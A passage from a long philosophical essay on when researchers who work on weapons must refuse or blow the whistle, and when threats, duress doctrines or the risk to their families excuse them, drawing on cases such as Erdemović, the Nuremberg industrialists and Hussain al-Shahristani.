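If Davis is right, an insider's silence is a way of taking part, and k should be as large for exposing as for refusing. The engineer's limit for exposing the targeting system would then rise from four years to 50, and she would have to go to prison. That is a lot to base on a change of category. Davis's view also makes her duty depend on whether resigning ends her contribution. Resigning probably doesn't end it if the army is still using her code, but someone who leaves before building anything becomes a bystander again.

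Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola base the duty to blow the whistle on the office a person holds (*Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, 2018). People in an organisation have powers for particular purposes and owe one another an account of how they use them. On this theory, reporting an abuse is an ordinary part of the job rather than a heroic last resort, and the organisation ought to make it safe. The theory explains why a safety tester's silence seems worse than a cleaner's, just as York's night guard owes the village more than a passing traveller does. It is less helpful when officials run a dangerous program exactly as the legislature intended, because then nobody is abusing an office.

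Exposing a state secret may itself be wrong. Candice Delmas, in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), calls leaking state secrets "political vigilantism", because the leaker takes over a decision that belongs to public authorities. She thinks it can still be justified, for instance when it reveals serious government wrongdoing and the leaker tries to limit the damage. Eric Boot's *Classified Public Whistleblowing* (2017) similarly treats such leaks as wrong unless strong enough reasons justify them. If Delmas and Boot are right, a leak needs a justification that a risky rescue does not. The engineer must subtract from H any harm that her disclosure would cause, and she has no duty to disclose if doing so would be wrong.

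In *Whistle-blowing and morality*, Bouville (2007) distrusts talk of duty. He cites interviews in which two thirds of whistleblowers had lost their jobs or had to retire, and 84% suffered severe depression or anxiety. The rate of job loss is much higher than in Beri and Baker's sample, and Bouville asks how anyone could make such an ordeal mandatory. He complains that writers on engineering ethics announce a duty to the public and then invent competing duties, such as a duty to one's family, to excuse people from it. He thinks an engineer would be more honest to say that she does not want to sacrifice her career, and to admit that speaking up is a choice. He suggests that anyone who would blame her for staying silent should first sell their house and send the money to starving people, which would save more lives than any whistleblower has.

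The house example shows that people fail to live up to Singer's principle, not that they owe strangers nothing. Bouville also argues that no one can be a hero for doing a duty, so whistleblowing cannot be both heroic and mandatory. York's guard is a counterexample, since she has a duty to blow the horn and is brave if she does. Bouville's complaint about invented duties is fairer, and the cost-limit rule answers it by openly counting the engineer's loss as her own. But nobody can measure k, and an engineer who wants to stay silent has an incentive to choose a small value.

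### When the work is already done

An engineer who learns of the fault only after finishing the targeting system can no longer refuse to build it. If her silence merely allows harm, a smaller sacrifice would excuse it than would excuse a colleague who keeps working, even though she has already made her full contribution. Barry and Øverland avoid this odd result by holding that people who have enabled harm must bear more than bystanders to protect those it now threatens, just as someone who pushed a child into a pond must sacrifice more to get him out. On this view, a former contributor's silence can be as hard to excuse as taking part. In the example, raising k from 1/50 to 1/30 would lift the limit for exposing the fault to more than six years, so she would have a duty to expose it even if she went to prison.

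How much more a researcher owes for having contributed depends on how easily she could have avoided it. An engineer who joined a company to work on electricity grids, as Sofia Liguori did, might have been unable to foresee that her employer would use her work in a weapon. Someone who joined a weapons team and ignored the first failed tests could have avoided contributing far more easily.

### The only witness

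Suppose an auditor who has done no work on the system is the only outsider to see the test results. If several colleagues could also report them, her report might lower the chance of the deaths by 2 percentage points, and her limit would be less than ten months. If nobody else could, the reduction might be 10 points and her limit four years. Vladimir Pasechnik, unlike the auditor, had reasons to speak both as a witness and as a contributor.

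Being the only witness makes her warning more useful, but it does not by itself increase k. Barry and Øverland require no more than a moderate sacrifice even in their pond and hospital cases, where only one person can help. Earlier silence can increase k, however. In *The Implications of Failing to Assist*, Barry and Øverland (2014) argue that someone who fails to help a person may have to make a greater sacrifice to help the same person later. An auditor who could have told an inspector in March, when doing so would have led only to an awkward meeting, has a weaker excuse for silence in September, when only a newspaper will listen and she will lose her job for speaking to it.

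Barry and Øverland also think that people who are unwilling to compensate a rescuer should not judge him harshly for declining to make a large sacrifice. Citizens who would not help pay for the auditor's legal defence or rent are therefore in a poor position to condemn her silence, whatever she owes the people in danger.

### A refusal that achieves nothing

Lise Meitner's refusal did not visibly delay the atomic bomb. If refusing makes no difference, p is zero, and under the rule, even the smallest loss excuses taking part. Bouville similarly holds that whistleblowing that achieves nothing was the wrong decision, or at best a right decision that nobody would want to make.

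But a researcher has to decide before she knows the result, so she can act only on the odds. Bouville himself compares the designer of the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed in 1907, with Columbus, who took a greater risk and was praised because it succeeded. The odds that a researcher's departure will make a difference are seldom exactly zero, since her replacement may be slower or less able and others may be encouraged to leave too.

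Even if her refusal had no chance of saving anyone, Barry's example of ten people pushing a boulder suggests that she would still have some duty to refuse. The victims could complain that she helped to kill them, but not that she made them worse off. It is hard to believe that this complaint could oblige her to go to prison without saving anyone, but it could oblige her to take another job at somewhat lower pay. George's case is harder, because if he refused, a keener rival would do the work. Refusing would make things worse, so only his own contribution to the weapons can give him a duty to turn the job down.

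## When does a threat excuse a scientist who complies?

A researcher whose likely loss falls below the cost limit has a duty to refuse, but a threat may frighten her into taking part anyway. Criminal courts treat this as duress, a threat of serious harm that makes someone do what they otherwise would not. In *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, Cassese (1997) reviewed decades of war-crimes cases and found that judges nearly always set the same conditions. The accused had to face an immediate threat of severe harm to life or limb and have no adequate way to avert it. The crime could not be out of proportion to the threat, and the accused must not have entered the situation voluntarily.

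Suppose an engineer in a closed state trains software that recognises faces in camera footage. In her second year, she learns that a police unit uses it to find members of a minority and kill them. She asks for other work, and her director says he will dismiss her if she leaves the project. A year later he warns that anyone who delays the project will go to prison for sabotage. She stays two more years, until the government falls. The new government puts her on trial for helping the killers.

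She needs a defence only because the killings were crimes. Few researchers will ever have to plead duress, because most weapons research is legal and so is keeping quiet about it. But judges have had to decide in real cases how much fear an ordinary person must resist, and their answers also help in judging researchers whose work is lawful.

Legal systems answer this differently. English judges developed the defence of duress case by case. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a draft for states to copy, and Pennsylvania Code's *Duress* (2010) repeats the draft's wording almost exactly. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers duress in Article 31(1)(d).

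| | English law | Model Penal Code | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Death or serious injury | Unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted | Death or serious bodily harm |
| Timing | Expected immediately or almost immediately | No fixed limit | Imminent, though bodily harm may also be continuing |
| Escape | Defence fails if she could reasonably have gone to the police or got away | Part of the test of reasonable firmness | She must act "necessarily and reasonably" |
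| Proportion | A reasonable person would have given in | A person of reasonable firmness would have given in | She must not intend a greater harm than she avoids |
| Own fault | Defence fails if she should have foreseen threats when she joined criminals | Defence fails if she was reckless; carelessness matters only for crimes of negligence | No express rule |
| Murder | No defence | Defence available | Defence available |

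The official commentary to the *Model Penal Code* calls it hypocritical to hold people to a standard judges could not meet themselves. Lord Bingham, who wrote the leading opinion on duress in the House of Lords case *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), worried more about false claims of duress. He thought the defence was unusually hard for prosecutors to disprove and preferred to tighten it wherever judges had a choice.

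### Dismissal first, then prison

The threat of dismissal would not excuse the engineer under any of these rules, because losing a job is neither an injury nor unlawful force. A threat of prison is harder to classify. In *Dao & Ors v R* (2012), the Court of Appeal considered the convictions of three people whom police had found in a cannabis factory in London. Their lawyer argued that a threat of unlawful imprisonment should be enough for duress. The judges upheld the convictions on the evidence and did not decide the point, but said they would be strongly disinclined to agree unless there was also a threat of death or serious injury.

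The judges in *Dao* distinguished concentration camps from ordinary imprisonment. Steane had broadcast for Germany during the Second World War after beatings and threats to send his wife and children to a camp. The judge who heard his appeal in 1947 spoke of duress by "fear of violence or imprisonment". The judges in *Dao* answered that imprisonment in a concentration camp could not be separated from a threat of death or serious injury. Steane won his appeal on another ground, that he might not have intended to help the enemy.

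The engineer's defence therefore depends on conditions in the prison. The threat of an ordinary sentence would probably not excuse her under English law, but the threat of a camp where guards beat and starve inmates might. Time in such a camp could also count as continuing bodily harm under the Rome Statute. Her case is easier under the Model Penal Code, which elsewhere defines unlawful force to include confinement. But a court would still have to decide whether a sentence under a dictatorship's own sabotage law was unlawful.

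### Years in which to get away

English and American judges have reached opposite results in cases of forced paperwork, which resembles research more than robbery does. William Batchelor, a property developer, obtained almost £675,000 in tax refunds with invoices he had mostly made up. He said that armed men had beaten him and threatened his children throughout the fraud. In *R v Batchelor* (2013), the Court of Appeal denied him the defence of duress even if his account was true, because he could have gone to the police at any time in two and a half years. PastPaperHero's *State v. Toscano*, a summary for law students, describes a New Jersey man who completed a false report under threat and also did not call the police. In 1977 the state's supreme court ordered a new trial and held that the threat did not have to be immediate.

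The English rule assumes that the police will help. Lord Bingham applied it so strictly that he disapproved of an earlier decision in favour of two teenage girls who had lied in court because a gang had threatened to cut them up. In the engineer's case, the police are making the threat. *R v Abdul-Hussain* is a closer parallel. Iraqi fugitives under sentence of death hijacked an aircraft because they feared that Sudan would deport them, and the Court of Appeal quashed their convictions because the danger had to be imminent but did not have to be immediate. The judges remarked that if Anne Frank had stolen a car to escape from Amsterdam, English law would not have required her to wait for the Gestapo to knock on the door. Lord Bingham later insisted that the harm be expected "immediately or almost immediately", so it is uncertain how much of this reasoning still applies.

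The International Criminal Court has been strict about duress as well. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted Dominic Ongwen in Uganda when he was a child, and he rose to command one of its brigades. He pleaded duress at his trial, but in 2021 the judges rejected the plea, partly because he had had chances to escape, as other fighters had done. An engineer who attended a conference abroad and then returned home would face the same objection, unless the state was holding her family.

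Threats are harder to judge when the work is slow, because on any single day the engineer adds almost nothing to the killings, while the threatened punishment is as severe as ever. If judges took each day separately, they might excuse her every time, and so excuse two years of work done under threat of prison, even though no threat could excuse that work as a whole. They can avoid this by judging the whole period, which also shows what else she could have done. Unlike a soldier in a firing squad, who has seconds to decide, an engineer has years in which to pretend to be ill, miss deadlines or leave a fault uncorrected. If she never tried any of these, it is hard to believe that she had no way out.

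### Joining freely

Aytach Hasan, the defendant in Lord Bingham's case, had worked as a driver for a woman who ran an escort agency. He said that her violent boyfriend forced him to burgle a house. The House of Lords ruled against him, holding that people who associate with criminals cannot plead duress if they ought to have foreseen threats of violence. Cassese also denies the defence to anyone who knowingly joins a unit set up to break the laws of war.

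Few researchers knowingly join such a unit, and face recognition has many harmless uses. But Cassese applies the same rule to someone who learns the truth later and then fails to leave. This could defeat the engineer's plea, because for a year after she learned about the killings, she could have left and lost only her job. The threat of prison came later, and the prosecution could argue that she had exposed herself to it by staying.

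### Erdemović and the firing squad

On 16 July 1995, Dražen Erdemović, a 23-year-old soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, went with seven others from his unit to a farm near Pilica in eastern Bosnia. *Prosecutor v. Drazen Erdemovic* (1997), a judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, records his account. He learned only on arrival that buses were bringing Muslim men from Srebrenica and that the unit was to shoot them. When he refused, his commander told him to hand over his rifle and stand in line with the victims. The soldiers killed about 1,200 people in five hours, and he believed he had shot about seventy of them.

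Erdemović confessed, and the first trial court sentenced him to ten years. It gave him no credit for the threat because nobody else had confirmed it. On appeal, the judges ruled by three votes to two that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people. The ICTY's *Erdemovic case* (1997) summarises the reasoning of two majority judges, Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah. They found no settled international rule, since countries such as France and Germany allow the defence for any crime, while England and most countries with similar law refuse it for murder. They therefore chose the rule they thought would best protect civilians. If a death threat could clear a soldier, commanders could secure immunity for their men by threatening them. The judges added that soldiers accept the risk of dying as part of the job, and that a court can take the threat into account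 in sentencing.

Erdemovic's sentence did change. The prosecution now accepted that the threat was real, and the new trial judges found that he had to "kill or be killed", according to the ICTY's *Drazen Erdemovic sentenced to 5 Years of imprisonment* (1998). They treated this as a reason for a lighter sentence, along with his confession and his help to investigators.

Cassese presided over the appeal and dissented. He wrote that law rests on "what society can reasonably expect of its members" and should not require martyrdom. He imagined a van driver who unknowingly brings prisoners to a place of execution, where the killers order him to shoot one of the prisoners or be killed himself. The prisoners will die whatever he does, so refusing would only add his own death to theirs. Cassese thought a light sentence would not answer this objection, because convicting the driver still implies that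 he should have let himself be killed.

Replaceability matters to a duress defence because of the test of proportion. Cassese concedes that killing an innocent person is normally out of proportion to any threat, and makes an exception where others would almost certainly have committed the crime anyway. But every member of a firing squad could say this about the others. Later that day, an officer ordered Erdemović to help kill about 500 men held in a public building in Pilica. He refused again, three comrades backed him, and this time he did not have to take part. By his account other soldiers killed the men, so he was right that the state could replace him, but he was also able to refuse without being killed.

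The majority limited its ruling to soldiers, so it does not settle the engineer's case. The Rome Statute, which governments adopted nine months later, is closer to Cassese's view because it does not exclude killing from the defence of duress. To use that defence, the engineer would have to show that she did not intend a greater harm than the one she avoided. She could plausibly show this if the police had adequate software without her, but not if hers let them find thousands of people they would otherwise have missed. The United States, China and Russia have not joined the court, so its judges could seldom try researchers from those countries.

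In England, duress would give a scientist no defence if a jury found that she had helped to commit murder. From 1975, judges allowed the defence to people who helped a killer under threat, such as a driver, but in *R v Howe* (1987) the House of Lords ruled that accomplices, like killers, could not use it. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018) notes that duress is still available on a charge of conspiracy to murder, so someone who agrees to a killing under threat may be in a stronger legal position if it never happens. The rule may change, as the Law Commission's *Homicide law* (2025) reopened the question of duress in murder cases, and the Commission expects to publish proposals on defences in summer 2027.

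### The industrialists at Nuremberg

Scientists usually resemble the managers who supplied a regime more than the soldiers who shot people for it. In 1947 and 1948, American military tribunals at Nuremberg tried the heads of three German companies, largely for using forced labour, and many pleaded necessity. Cassese names the Flick and I.G. Farben trials as well-known cases where the plea succeeded, though for crimes other than killing.

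In the Flick case, the judges acquitted four of the six defendants of using forced labour. The government had set the steel company's quotas and assigned its workers, and the judges accepted that the secret police would have punished any obstruction savagely and at once. They convicted the other two, Friedrich Flick and one of his managers, Bernhard Weiss, because Weiss had asked for a larger order of freight cars and for Russian prisoners to build them, with Flick's approval.

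The judges in the I.G. Farben case turned this into a rule that a defendant could not plead necessity if he did more than the government required or acted on his own initiative. They convicted five of the chemical company's men over forced labour, much of it at the factory it built beside Auschwitz. Four were chemists, including Otto Ambros, who had helped choose the site and overseen nerve gas production. Most of their colleagues on the board were not convicted on this charge. Judge Paul Hebert dissented, arguing that the whole board had willingly adopted forced labour as company policy.

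The Krupp judges saw such men as Hebert did. They found that the arms maker's managers had wanted what the government wanted, so they had not acted because of a threat. They also found that if the managers had refused, Alfried Krupp might have lost his factories and the others their posts, but that these losses could not justify what they did to workers who had no choice. The judges added that even in a concentration camp, the managers would have been no worse off than the many labourers they exposed to hunger and bombing. Australia's Attorney-General's Department similarly concludes that, under the federal criminal code, a person must sometimes endure the threatened harm rather than commit the offence.

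Initiative is a sensible test of willingness for a factory manager but an awkward one for a researcher, because having ideas is her job. An engineer who suggests a better way to match faces may be working hard out of fear of suspicion. Kapitsa held that nobody can produce good ideas to order, which would mean that no threat could have forced the suggestion out of her, but some frightened people do good work. Andrei Tupolev designed one of the best Soviet bombers of the war as a prisoner in a secret police design bureau. Better evidence of willingness would be something she sought for herself, such as a bigger budget, a promotion or more cameras.

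### What refusers feared and what happened to them

After the war, many Germans who had shot civilians said that they would have been killed for refusing. David Kitterman tested this claim in *Those Who Said "No!"* (1988), using mostly records of post-war investigations. He documented 85 cases of soldiers, policemen and SS men who refused to take part in executions. More than half suffered no consequences. Most of the others received a reprimand, a threat, a transfer or a setback in their careers. Kitterman found no proven case of a man executed for refusing. One refuser, the police officer Klaus Hornig, was imprisoned in Buchenwald, but he had also told his men that they had a right to disobey criminal orders.

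Defence lawyers had decades to look for a case of a man shot for refusing orders, and every reason to find one, so missing testimony probably doesn't explain why none is known. Cassese notes that in a British trial over the murder of 50 airmen who had escaped from the prison camp Stalag Luft III, the prosecutor asked the defence for such a case and it could not produce one. The finding is harder to apply to scientists. A commander could excuse a squeamish policeman and call on another, but a state may punish a rare specialist because it cannot easily replace her. The finding also does not carry over to other regimes. Erdemović said he had seen an officer order the killing of a man who disobeyed.

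It is unclear whether fear excuses the German shooters if they were honestly mistaken about the danger. In England, a mistaken fear can excuse if it was reasonable. LCCSA's *R v S & ORS* (2003) reports that Afghans who hijacked an aircraft to Stansted did not have to prove that a threat existed, only that they reasonably believed in one. The trial judge in Hasan's case had told the jury that a genuine belief was enough, but Lord Bingham said that the belief must also be reasonable. Current German law is similar. It punishes someone who wrongly believes that she is under duress only if she could have avoided the mistake, and then less severely.

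This seems right for researchers too. Secretive governments benefit from exaggerated rumours about punishment, and an engineer who has heard only the rumours cannot fairly be blamed for believing them. Her excuse is weaker if two colleagues have left the project and she still sees them regularly, because she then has evidence that leaving is less dangerous than the rumours suggest. It is also weaker if she never tried to find out whether the rumours were true, because someone who wants to stay may prefer to believe them.

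### Excuse or justification

English judges treat duress as an excuse. The Crown Prosecution Service points out that an accomplice remains guilty even when the person who carried out the crime has a defence of duress, which makes sense if the act was still wrong. The director who threatened the engineer would be responsible for her work, and so would an unthreatened colleague who helped her. But the Rome Statute's ban on intending a greater harm, like Cassese's requirement that the crime be the lesser evil, suggests that someone under duress may sometimes do the right thing, as a clerk probably does when she forges an invoice because a gangster will otherwise shoot her. The Model Penal Code puts such choices under a separate defence and leaves duress for people who made the worse choice but could not fairly be expected to do better.

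The philosopher Jeff McMahan applies the distinction to soldiers in *Killing in War* (2009). He rejects Michael Walzer's argument that soldiers on both sides of a war may kill each other, whichever side is in the wrong, partly because governments force them to fight. McMahan argues that a threat against one person gives him no right to kill another who has done nothing to deserve it. At most the threat excuses him, and often only in part, since many soldiers would face prison rather than death for refusing to fight and may be in more danger at the front. He also thinks their victims may defend themselves even against soldiers who are largely free of blame.

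If McMahan is right, a threat cannot justify the engineer in helping to kill thousands, however frightened she was. The hunted people could rightly destroy her software, and a colleague who quietly corrupted its training data would not wrong her. Cassese's van driver is a harder case for McMahan, because the prisoner will die within minutes whoever fires. Some people would say that the driver may shoot, and others that he acts wrongly but should not be punished. The engineer could argue that her victims would have died anyway, but only about those the police would have found without her.

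## How much risk may a researcher impose on a family?

Hussain al-Shahristani, an Iraqi nuclear chemist, refused to help Saddam Hussein build an atomic bomb and spent more than eleven years in prison, mostly in Abu Ghraib, outside Baghdad. His wife, Bernice, brought their children to see him there once a month. She recalled in The Irish Times' *Two survivors who witnessed Saddam's brutality* that Sundays and Wednesdays were execution days. Officials told the relatives in the morning, and by the afternoon the families' cars were queuing with coffins on their roofs. Her son once asked her whether one of the coffins was for his father.

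Shahristani's wife, Bernice, waited 39 days after his arrest for her first visit, and she recognised his jacket before she recognised him. Armed agents had moved into the family's house, according to *Iraq's chamber of horrors* (Fisk, 1997). Shahristani wanted her to take the children abroad, which he said would have made prison much easier for him, but she told him she would never go while he was alive. Her hands still trembled constantly years after his escape.

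### Why the police arrested him

Short accounts usually say that Shahristani went to prison for refusing. The presenter of CNN's *Interview With Hussain al-Shahristani* (2003) gave that reason and said his term was twelve years. The Philippine Star's *Iraq dissident urges US* (2003) gives the same reason but a term of eleven years. Shahristani gave the same account himself when he accepted a human rights award. In the speech, which appears in IBBC's *Shahristani Honoured At Top Freedoms Awards Ceremony* (2012), he said that in December 1979 he had to choose between working on the weapon and facing the consequences of refusing.

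Coll (2024), in *The Achilles Trap*, puts the events in a different order. The secret police arrested Shahristani on 4 December 1979 over his contacts with the Dawa Party, an underground Shia movement. He sympathised with the revolution in Iran but did not belong to the party. The police tortured him for 22 days and offered to release him if he named his colleague Jafar Dhia Jafar as a traitor, but he refused. Barzan al-Tikriti, Saddam's half-brother and intelligence chief, did not ask him for a bomb until about seven months after the arrest.

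Shahristani's account to Fisk supports Coll's account of the arrest. The security director confronted him with an acquaintance who had seen him at the mosque, and said nothing about a refusal. But Shahristani also said that he had protested to Saddam in person that year against turning nuclear research to military use. That is possible if Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, is right that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005), however, Jafar's memoir dates the effort from June 1981, when Israel bombed Iraq's new reactor. The Irish Times' *Saddam torture victim to attend trial* gives two reasons for the arrest, his objection to military work and his criticism of the mass arrests of Shia. Probably both had put him under suspicion, and his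 religious contacts gave the police an occasion to arrest him.

Shahristani escaped on 14 February 1991, according to the Irish Times' account of the family, or in March, according to the Mail & Guardian's *From prisoner to prime minister* (2004). Either date makes his captivity a little over eleven years, so CNN's figure is too high. Coll writes that prisoners in Shahristani's part of Abu Ghraib could have no visitors, but Bernice, who was there, says the visits went on for eleven years. Coll's description may apply only to the first months.

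The reason for Shahristani's arrest affects how much of his family's suffering resulted from his refusal. If the police came because of the mosque, they would have arrested him regardless of his views on bombs. But Barzan then offered him a way out. The police had arrested Jafar in January 1980 after he wrote to Saddam on his friend's behalf, and he was free after 21 months, having agreed to work on the weapon. Shahristani refused for the last time in the summer of 1981, and guards took him back to Abu Ghraib. His refusal therefore probably kept him from his wife and children for almost ten years.

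### When other people pay

Shahristani said he never regretted his stand. He was entitled to give up his own freedom, but not his son's childhood. Woollard argues that people's bodies and lives belong to them, which means that a researcher doesn't have to sacrifice her life for strangers and may not sacrifice her children's lives for them either. She also owes her children duties she owes nobody else, because she brought them into the world and everyone else has left their care to her.

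Officials threaten a researcher's relatives because the researcher loves them. Shahristani told Fisk about a young man whose interrogators threatened to rape his wife in front of him unless he confessed. Shahristani also told The Philippine Star that he was luckier than many fellow prisoners, because the police had not tortured his children or raped the women of his family. Khidhir Hamza, another scientist in the bomb program, recalls in an extract from his memoir on Simon & Schuster's website that when he packed to flee, he expected his wife and three sons to follow him into the dungeons if anyone found out. Hamza later made claims about Iraqi weapons that proved false, so he is a poor witness to what the police would have done, but his account of his own fear is easier to believe.

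### Three ways to count a family's loss

William Godwin argued in 1793 that relatives count like anyone else. If a fire trapped Archbishop Fénelon, whose books would benefit thousands, and his chambermaid, and only one could be saved, Godwin thought one should save Fénelon even if the maid were one's own mother. A researcher who agreed would give a loss to her son no more weight than the same loss to a stranger. She could add that the people the weapon kills also have families. Bernard Williams thought such impartiality missed something about love. In his view, a man who saves his drowning wife rather than a stranger has had "one thought too many" if he first reflects that morality permits it.

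Most people believe that special duties make a loss to one's own family count for more. Robert Goodin explained these duties in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) by dependence, since a child relies on her parents more than on anybody else. On his account, the duty weakens if grandparents or friends can take over. Samuel Scheffler has described the objection that special duties give extra protection to people who already have somebody to look after them, while an orphan in the town where the weapon lands, for example, has no parent to give her interests extra weight.

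A third view is that no harm to a family can cancel a duty owed to far more people. A mother may not take drugs from a hospital ward to cure her daughter if ten patients would die without them, however much she owes her daughter. If building the weapon is like taking those drugs, a researcher may not build it for the sake of her family.

The engineer with the faulty targeting system shows how far these views diverge. She had to refuse as long as her own loss, C, stayed below k × p × H, which came to five years of healthy life. If refusing also brings a loss F on her family, and w is the weight of their loss against her own, the rule becomes

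C + w × F < k × p × H

Suppose she would lose two years, and her husband and son would together lose the equivalent of four because the state bars them from good jobs and schools. Then w is 1/50, the weight used earlier for pure rescue, if they count like strangers whom somebody else is harming, and 1 if a year of theirs counts as much as a year of hers.

| View | w | Total loss | Limit | Must she refuse? |
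|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives count like anyone else | 1/50 | about 2.1 years | 5 years | Yes |
| Special duties give them more weight | 1 | 6 years | 5 years | No |
| Their loss cannot cancel the duty | 0 | 2 years | 5 years | Yes |

On the second view she may still refuse, because her duty to the civilians outweighs her family's loss of four years, counted separately from her own loss. If her husband and son stood to lose six years, their loss would outweigh that duty, and she would be wrong to refuse even if she did not mind her own loss. Someone may be admired for accepting a ruinous loss beyond the cost limit, but she may wrong her son by imposing the same loss on him.

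The third view is most plausible when refusing would protect the larger number. If the system threatens 50 civilians and a researcher's refusal lowers the chance of their deaths by one percentage point, she saves half a life on average. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother, who lived only for him, and trying to join the Free French in England. Staying would certainly help her, but if he left he might end up in a Spanish camp or at a desk. A researcher with a replacement waiting is in much the same position, because refusing may do very little for the "far more people" she has a duty to protect. The ward example is still a reason not to work on the program, because it concerns what she does to people, not how many she saves. It is a much weaker reason to expose the program, because someone who stays silent about a weapon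 she never worked on has not harmed anyone herself, as she would by taking their medicine.

### A spouse who agrees

Bernice Shahristani chose to stay in Baghdad. Her choice did not reduce her suffering, so someone who simply adds up losses would count all of it. But a wife can release her husband from part of what he owes her, and on the special-duties view her loss then counts for less. If she had gone to Canada and he had still refused, she would have suffered less, so some of her suffering was her own sacrifice.

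Her consent was limited. Coll reports that in the autumn of 1979 Shahristani told her to be ready to leave Iraq at any time, so she had a warning, but nobody asked her before Barzan made his offer. A spouse fully consents only if she knows roughly what may happen, can say no, and agrees while her answer can still affect the decision.

Telling relatives enough to judge a risk before asking them to accept it can be dangerous. In June 1934, Stalin's government passed a law against soldiers who fled abroad. An adult relative who had known of the plan and kept quiet faced five to ten years in prison, while one who lived with the soldier but knew nothing faced five years' exile in Siberia. A soldier who confided in his wife could therefore expose her to prison instead of exile if she kept quiet. In the United States, a researcher who shows her husband classified test results so that he can judge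 the risk for himself breaks the law. She can avoid this by asking him only about the consequences for the family. He can say whether he could live on one salary, or raise the children alone while she was in prison, without knowing how the system works.

If a relative objects to a researcher's plan to refuse the work or expose the program, his objection should not always decide what she does. He can fairly refuse to go to prison for something he didn't cause. He has a much weaker claim that she should keep building a weapon because the family has got used to the money.

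### A child who cannot

Parents constantly expose their children to risk, for example by moving to another city or driving on a motorway. They usually do so for the child's own good, or for a modest gain to the household at little risk to the child. Parents ordinarily decide whether a child will attend a cheaper school or live in a smaller flat, but not whether the child will spend ten years without a father or grow up under police surveillance.

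Some parents hope that the child will approve when she is grown up. She may, but a parent who wants to act has a strong motive to predict her approval, and she could be proud of her father and still have been harmed by what happened. On the special-duties view, a spouse can release the parent from a duty but a small child can't, and nobody can do it for her, so her loss still counts in full when the spouse's counts for less. Godwin would answer that the weapon's victims include small children who have not consented either. This is a good reply to a parent whose work helps to kill those children, but it is weaker when the parent could only warn the victims.

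### Relatives in the path of the same danger

According to Coll, Shahristani believed Saddam would use any weapon against Iraqis first. Shahristani's wife and children lived in Baghdad and belonged to the community the regime was arresting. If he was right, he was refusing partly on their behalf.

This argument is sound, but the benefit to the family is usually small. Suppose a researcher's refusal lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone by one in a million. A daughter with 70 years left to live gains, on average, about 37 minutes. That does not make up for a single missed birthday, let alone a parent in prison. So a researcher who says "I am doing this for my children" is mostly doing it for other people's children, and she should justify it to her own on that basis. The exception is a danger aimed at a small group that includes the family, where one person's act may change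 their chances noticeably.

### Punishing families as policy

The Nazi government called its practice of punishing relatives *Sippenhaft*, or kin liability. After Claus von Stauffenberg's bomb failed to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944, the regime arrested the plotters' relatives whether or not they had known of the plot. This was illegal even under Third Reich law, according to the Buchenwald Memorial. Stauffenberg's wife Nina had shared his disgust with the regime but did not know his precise plans (HistoryNet). The regime sent her to Ravensbrück concentration camp. It also sent Stauffenberg's brother Alexander, an army officer in Greece who knew nothing of the plot, to a camp (Jewish Virtual Library).

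The youngest relatives went to a children's home at Bad Sachsa, which officials had prepared for up to 200 children. The German Resistance Memorial Center's *Our true identity was to be destroyed* describes how the staff gave the children new names, forbade them to use their old ones and often separated brothers and sisters. The regime apparently meant to have the smallest adopted. In late September, the Gestapo began returning children to mothers who were being released from prison. Other families stayed in custody. Buchenwald Memorial's *Kin Liability* records that 40 relatives arrived at the camp in March 1945, and that a woman who joined them at the end of the month found children aged ten, seven and four among them.

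Soviet punishment of relatives was more systematic. A secret police order of August 1937 sent the wives of men convicted as traitors to labour camps for five to eight years and their children to orphanages. It exempted wives who had denounced their husbands. A scientist could not read this order, although he could read the 1934 law and estimate how the state would punish his parents if he fled.

Both states aimed these measures at assassins, soldiers, deserters and people they accused of treason. Turning down a research project did not by itself put a scientist in any of those groups, so his relatives were probably in much more danger if he fled or passed on secrets than if he quietly declined. In Stalin's worst years, though, the police could call almost anything treason.

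### Does giving in reward the threat?

Nazi officials applied kin liability unevenly, but Loeffel (2007) argues in *Sippenhaft, Terror and Fear in Nazi Germany* that the fear it caused largely made up for this. If nearly everyone gives in, a government can control thousands of people by arresting a few families. A researcher who complies to protect his son therefore gives the government slightly more reason to threaten the next researcher's son. One concession may also not be enough. Jafar gave in under house arrest and went on to lead Iraq's bomb program for years.

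This does not mean that one parent should defy the threat. His defiance might slightly discourage officials from threatening other families, but his son would suffer for it. Officials might also carry out the threat so that the next person believes them. The Nazi regime punished the July plotters' families after Stauffenberg was dead and could no longer be coerced. Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, whom the regime suspected of a part in the plot, took poison rather than stand trial, partly because he knew his wife and children would suffer if he were tried. The regime left them alone and gave him a state funeral as a war hero, so his suicide protected them but also helped the government hide that he had turned against it. Officials could lose a great deal by carrying out the threat against a hundred researchers who refused together, but little by carrying it out against one.

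A researcher can also weaken the threat in advance. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat fails against someone who cannot comply. Shahristani told Barzan that he knew nothing about making atomic bombs, and his specialities were of little direct use for making one. Barzan did not believe him, but he might have believed a less famous chemist. Jafar put his two teenage sons out of reach by sending them to England before Christmas 1979, while his wife was already there, and then wrote to Saddam a second time about his friend. Moving relatives abroad is now harder for some of China's AI researchers because their relatives need approval to travel.

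A researcher who could have sent his family to safety but did not has a weaker case for claiming later that the danger to them made refusal impossible. His claim is much stronger if the state had already closed the border to them. In either case, officials who harm a child are guilty of that harm, but their guilt does not entitle a father to ignore what he knew they would do.

### Income, visas and health insurance

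Most researchers' families will never be sent to a camp, but in the United States they may lose access to their doctor if the researcher resigns, because health insurance often comes through an employer. In 2025 the average employer family plan cost almost $27,000 a year, of which the employer usually paid about three quarters. Someone who resigns can generally keep the plan for up to 18 months if she pays the full price herself. A researcher who resigns in London is still covered by the National Health Service, which doesn't depend on employment.

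Visas also tie relatives to the job. If an engineer on an H-1B visa resigns, her husband can lose his own career if his work permit depends on her status.

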